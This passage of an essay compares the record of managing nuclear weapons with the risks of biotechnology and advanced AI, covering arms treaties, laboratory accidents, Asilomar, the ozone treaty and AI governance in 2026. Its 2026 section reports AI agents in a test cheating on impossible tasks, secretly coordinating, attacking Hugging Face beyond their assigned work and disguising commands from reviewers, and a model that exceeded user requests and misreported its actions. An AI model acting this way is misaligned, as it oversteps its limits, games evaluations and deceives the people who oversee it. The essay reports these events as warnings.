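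The two studies differ sharply on how often models use nuclear weapons, probably because the tasks were so different. Payne's models were trying to win a long contest in which each side provoked the other, while the models in the second study gave one piece of advice about one situation. Neither study compared the models with people in the same position, so we cannot tell from them whether the models judge worse than a human adviser would. Both tested models that are no longer the newest. A model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, and *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* found that two simple changes to how people used the models substantially reduced escalation in a war game. Still, the results show that a government cannot assume an AI adviser will be calm and consistent.

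### The temptation to automate

A government might automate a launch decision for reasons unrelated to better judgement. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes an experiment with members of the British parliament and the general public. In the scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens Britain and other NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they come to its aid. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, if an automated system would carry it out. Automation removes the chance that a human leader will lose their nerve, but a machine also could not be relied on to doubt a false alarm, as Petrov did.

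The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as Perimeter or Dead Hand, that would pass authority to launch to a lower-ranking officer if it detected a nuclear attack and lost contact with the leadership. Some people who worked on it later said that it was meant to discourage haste, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain could wait to see whether a warning was real. Automation designed this way can make a hasty launch less likely, but other designs can make a nuclear threat more dangerous, and a government that wants to coerce its neighbours has a reason to choose one of those.

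Of all these remedies, AI has the most obvious potential to keep lowering the risk, because developers can improve a model much faster than evolution or education can improve people. But developers would have the same shortage of feedback as human forecasters, since no two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war from which a model could learn what works. Rival governments would also be adopting AI, and if each used it to act faster, leaders could get better advice but have less time to consider it. Regular fail-safe reviews might catch some of these problems, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative warns that earlier reviews were able to assume that equipment behaves largely as its designers intended, which may not be true of AI. Reviewers would need to test each new model before the armed forces relied on it, and again whenever its instructions or sources of information changed.

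## How far does the nuclear record apply to biotechnology and AI?

In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe this century at one in six. He estimates the risk at about one in a thousand from nuclear war, one in thirty from engineered pandemics and one in ten from AI whose goals conflict with those of humans. These are guesses, but if they are even roughly right, most of the danger comes from technologies with a much shorter record than nuclear weapons.

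### If the bomb had been easy to make

People have managed nuclear weapons so far partly because the weapons are hard to make, which has nothing to do with judgement. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later research showed that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, some metal and a battery had been enough.

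Szilard could not have kept the secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why, which would have spread the idea. A government could have closed its physics departments, but scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In Bostrom's story, extortionists, nihilists and people who are merely curious destroy many cities. In the optimistic version, the survivors live under constant surveillance, and the police may execute anyone caught with forbidden materials.

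Only governments could make the material for nuclear weapons, so they only had to restrain each other. They did this fairly well. *A Brief History of Existential Risk* (Beard and Bronson, 2023) cites estimates that up to 56 states have at some time been capable of starting a nuclear weapons programme, and only ten ever built the weapons. But part of this success counts as luck, because nobody decided that plutonium should be scarce.

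Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people cannot put a ball back. His vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing what almost everybody opposes, and governments cannot reliably solve global problems when their vital security interests are at stake. Human motives also vary so much that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population,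 so it need not be an existential catastrophe.

Bostrom's argument is a more general form of the pessimistic argument, in which risk accumulates with each new invention rather than each year. It also doesn't have to assume that leaders misjudge, because if anybody could make a bomb from household materials, wise presidents would not be enough to prevent disaster. Bostrom describes other civilisation-ending technologies that ordinary leaders would be tempted to use, such as a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first.

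He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also does not think the hypothesis means that civilisation is doomed, since new defences could end a period of vulnerability. But a general solution would need much stronger global governance and, for some inventions, real-time surveillance of everyone in the world.

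The economist Robin Hanson says in a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, that he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, bombs, germs, hacking or anything else. He also worries that planning around extreme and very unlikely cases leads to bad policy. Other critics fear that the remedy, a worldwide surveillance state, could become a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe, and that oppression might increase the number of people who want to destroy everything.

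Hanson is right that the trend needs evidence, but a record of past attacks could not rule out a black ball, because the first one would break the trend. The cost and skill that an attack requires are better evidence. Fear of tyranny is a strong objection to universal surveillance, but not to Bostrom's narrower proposals, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that laboratories would not need their own machines.

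### Where the comparison holds

The table compares the three technologies on seven features that have made nuclear weapons manageable or dangerous. The nuclear record is too optimistic a guide on features where biotechnology or AI is harder to manage than nuclear weapons, and too pessimistic on features where it is easier.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Biotechnology | Advanced AI | The nuclear record is |
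|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nine states | Thousands of laboratories | A few leading developers and many followers | Too hopeful |
| Scarce materials | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Few, and microbes multiply | Chips for training, but finished models are easy to copy | Too hopeful, especially for biotechnology |
| Visibility of use | Unmistakable | May look like a natural outbreak | May stay hidden in software | Too hopeful |
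| Clear harm to the user | Retaliation | Disease may spread back to the attacker | Uncertain and delayed | Too hopeful, especially for AI |
| Commercial incentive | Small | Large | Very large | Too hopeful |
| Time to respond | Minutes | Days to months | Anything from seconds to years | Too gloomy for biotechnology, mixed for AI |
| Danger needs a decision to attack | Yes, even after a false alarm | No | No | Too hopeful |

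The number of actors matters because each one adds to the overall risk. If each of nine states had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the annual chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 0.9 percent. With a thousand laboratories at the same level, it would be 63 percent. Each laboratory would have to be about 110 times safer than each state to bring the risk back to 0.9 percent. Most laboratories do nothing nearly that dangerous, but a standard of care that is tolerable for nine governments could be far too low for a whole industry.

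Materials are a weaker barrier in biology than they were for the bomb. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. Skill is still a barrier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and trained scientists, but its attempts in the 1990s to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin failed, and it turned to nerve gas. AI might lower this barrier by giving people expert advice.

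Deterrence needs a visible attack and an attacker who can be punished. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI took about seven years to name its suspect, a scientist at the army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before prosecutors could charge him.

Commercial incentives make restraint harder for biotechnology and AI than for nuclear weapons. Limits on these technologies can delay cures as well as profits, whereas dismantling a warhead deprives no one of medicine. Companies have some incentive to avoid disasters because they have customers and can face lawsuits, but this incentive is weakest for catastrophes that would leave no one alive to bring a lawsuit.

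Biotechnology is clearly easier to manage than nuclear weapons in only one respect: there is more time to respond. A president may have ten minutes to respond to a missile warning, but an epidemic takes weeks to spread, and doctors can test, isolate and vaccinate people. In 2003 health authorities stopped SARS, a new and deadly disease, mainly by isolating patients, after about 8,000 people had caught it. No comparable defence exists once missiles are in the air. Governments may have years to write rules for AI but only seconds to stop a particular system.

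### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the clearest case of a government defeating a safeguard it had helped create. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and Britain in opening the Biological Weapons Convention for signature. Beard and Bronson say the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War met, did vital background work for the treaty. The convention bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system.

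Soviet leaders signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded the programme it banned. They hid much of the work in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that also made vaccines. The whole programme employed tens of thousands of people and prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too. Western governments had suspicions but learned the scale of the programme only when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992 and ordered it to stop, but outside inspectors have never had access to several of the military laboratories.

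Governments could count missile silos by satellite, but a vaccine factory looks much like a biological weapons factory. Fear that the disease would spread back to its user did not stop the Soviet government from preparing smallpox as a weapon. That fear may have helped prevent its use, since no one has shown that Soviet forces ever used biological weapons in war.

The programme also killed Soviet citizens by accident. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. In the 1990s a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson mapped where the victims were when the spores escaped and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

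Civilian laboratories have also had accidents. Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, died of smallpox in 1978 after the virus escaped from a laboratory in her building. In 2004 workers at a Beijing institute caught SARS, which spread to other people and killed one worker's mother. The influenza virus that spread around the world in 1977 was so similar to strains from about 1950 that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Researchers still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory or from animals. If it came from a laboratory, such escapes have killed many millions of people.

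The nuclear record is most misleading about accidents, because no nuclear warhead has gone off by accident. Officers could end the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 by not acting on them, but a virus that has escaped from a laboratory spreads without anyone choosing to spread it. None of the known laboratory escapes came close to ending civilisation, though. They are evidence that containment fails, not that a pathogen capable of ending civilisation exists.

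### Asilomar and after

Biologists also set one of the best examples of restraint before a disaster. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues worldwide to pause certain experiments that moved genes between organisms until experts could assess the hazards. Researchers appear to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a ban on the most dangerous. The US National Institutes of Health turned these recommendations into rules in 1976, then relaxed them as the feared hazards did not appear.

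Conditions were favourable because few laboratories could do the work, most relied on public money, and a modern biotechnology industry hardly existed. The scientists were postponing experiments more than giving them up. They also left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet government was building Biopreparat.

Later restraint has been less steady. In 2011 two research groups announced that they had altered bird flu so that it could pass between ferrets through the air. Flu researchers paused such work in January 2012 for a planned 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The American government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, allowed them again in 2017 under a new review process, and suspended funding for dangerous ones in 2025. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins, although nearly everybody else in the field had held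 back and the organisers of an international summit had called such a step irresponsible in 2015.

A recent case looks more like Asilomar. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of those in natural life, so the bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. Some of the scientists had hoped to make mirror life themselves. They gave the warning when the technology was probably at least a decade away and little money was yet at stake.

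### Why the ozone layer was easier

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the strongest evidence that governments can deal with a global danger before it becomes a catastrophe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs, the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. British scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. Governments signed the protocol two years later, before researchers had firmly established that CFCs had caused the hole. The first version required countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs. They later tightened it to a full phase-out, and every country has joined.

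CFCs were easier to control because they had few producers, profitable substitutes and no military value. DuPont, the largest producer, had resisted regulation for years but came to support international limits and in 1988 promised to stop making CFCs. The Montreal Protocol also gave countries reasons to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund that helped poorer ones switch to substitutes.

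Cheating on the CFC ban also leaves traces in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising, and others soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell sharply. Nobody could have detected Biopreparat that way. The damage to the ozone layer also grew over decades, so a weak first treaty left time for a better one.

AI has one of these advantages. Only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, so governments can apply controls there. But a weaker model is a poor substitute for a rival's stronger one, and both companies and armed forces expect to gain from being ahead. According to CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026), one expert thinks that getting companies and countries to slow down could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

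### AI in 2026: did people act on the warnings?

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began an experiment in which tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, tried to exploit flaws in test software. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. But errors in the test had made some tasks impossible, and agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and a colleague from Redwood Research, reconstructs the events. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, despite recognising that this was outside their assigned tasks. They seem to have been trying mainly to find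 out how the test was scored.

Nobody at OpenAI had decided to attack Hugging Face. The attack grew out of a simulated exercise. A simulation was also involved in 1979, when a simulated attack got into a real warning system. The attack on Hugging Face wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs had ended, and the investigators do not know why so many ended then. METR also mentions a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which METR did not investigate.

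The attack was far from a catastrophe, but one of the investigators wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. OpenAI responded better than the officers who altered evidence at Malmstrom in 1962. It let the investigators work on its premises for six days and gave them more than a thousand transcripts. They had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The attacking agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried about discouraging others from inviting investigators in.

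On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 people eventually signed. They were more concerned about AI that automates AI research than about break-ins, because it might speed up progress beyond anybody's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. So they asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down together.

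In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra for safety reasons, before it had harmed any customer. Tests had shown that the model might do more than users asked and then misreport its actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026).

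Governments did less. The day after the news about Astra, President Donald Trump and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump also rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The White House did take steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, like the one Kennedy and Khrushchev set up between their governments after the Cuban missile crisis.

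In November six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which commits them to building a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models and managing their risks (Élysée, *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, 2026). But the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026). The Montreal Protocol's first limits were too weak, but they were binding and the largest producers accepted them.

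The most detailed proposals came from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits. The laws would also put independent evaluators inside AI companies and limit the speed of development. He suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one, and that governments be able to block training or releases. He opposes stopping altogether because he thinks that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that people can build it safely.

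Amodei also rejects a central step in the pessimistic argument, the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risk depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. He is right that the risk is not fixed, but the pessimistic argument still holds if people will not choose well enough, for long enough, to keep it close to zero. Amodei partly concedes this by calling for legislation, because he does not expect every company to be careful without it.

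Amodei's critics doubt that he should be the one to choose. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and that keep out smaller rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and argues against letting the industry police itself. A leading company may well gain if everybody has to slow down. That is a reason to have others write the rules, but it does not show that the rules are unnecessary. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also favoured the countries that already had nuclear weapons, yet it helped limit how many countries acquired them.

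The hopeful reading of 2026 is that the warnings came early. People inside the industry asked for limits on their own work, and a company withdrew a product. Anthropic also delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks. Outsiders investigated a serious incident within weeks, whereas the American public waited decades to learn about several of the nuclear accidents.

The gloomy reading is that the companies understood the danger and kept racing. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found no new laws and no real enforcement in the eleven weeks from Amodei's first appeal in September to the start of December, while the models kept getting stronger. Their colleague reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies' most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new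 ones.

Both readings fit the events, because the danger has clearly been recognised but not yet clearly limited. Five months is a short time by historical standards. The United States and the Soviet Union took about nine months after the Cuban crisis to agree on a partial test ban, and governments took thirteen years to get from Molina and Rowland's discovery to the Montreal Protocol. But missiles and CFCs did not become much more powerful while diplomats talked. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for a slower pace so that work on preventing the risks could keep up with the technology. A treaty that took thirteen years would have to govern systems that nobody can yet describe.
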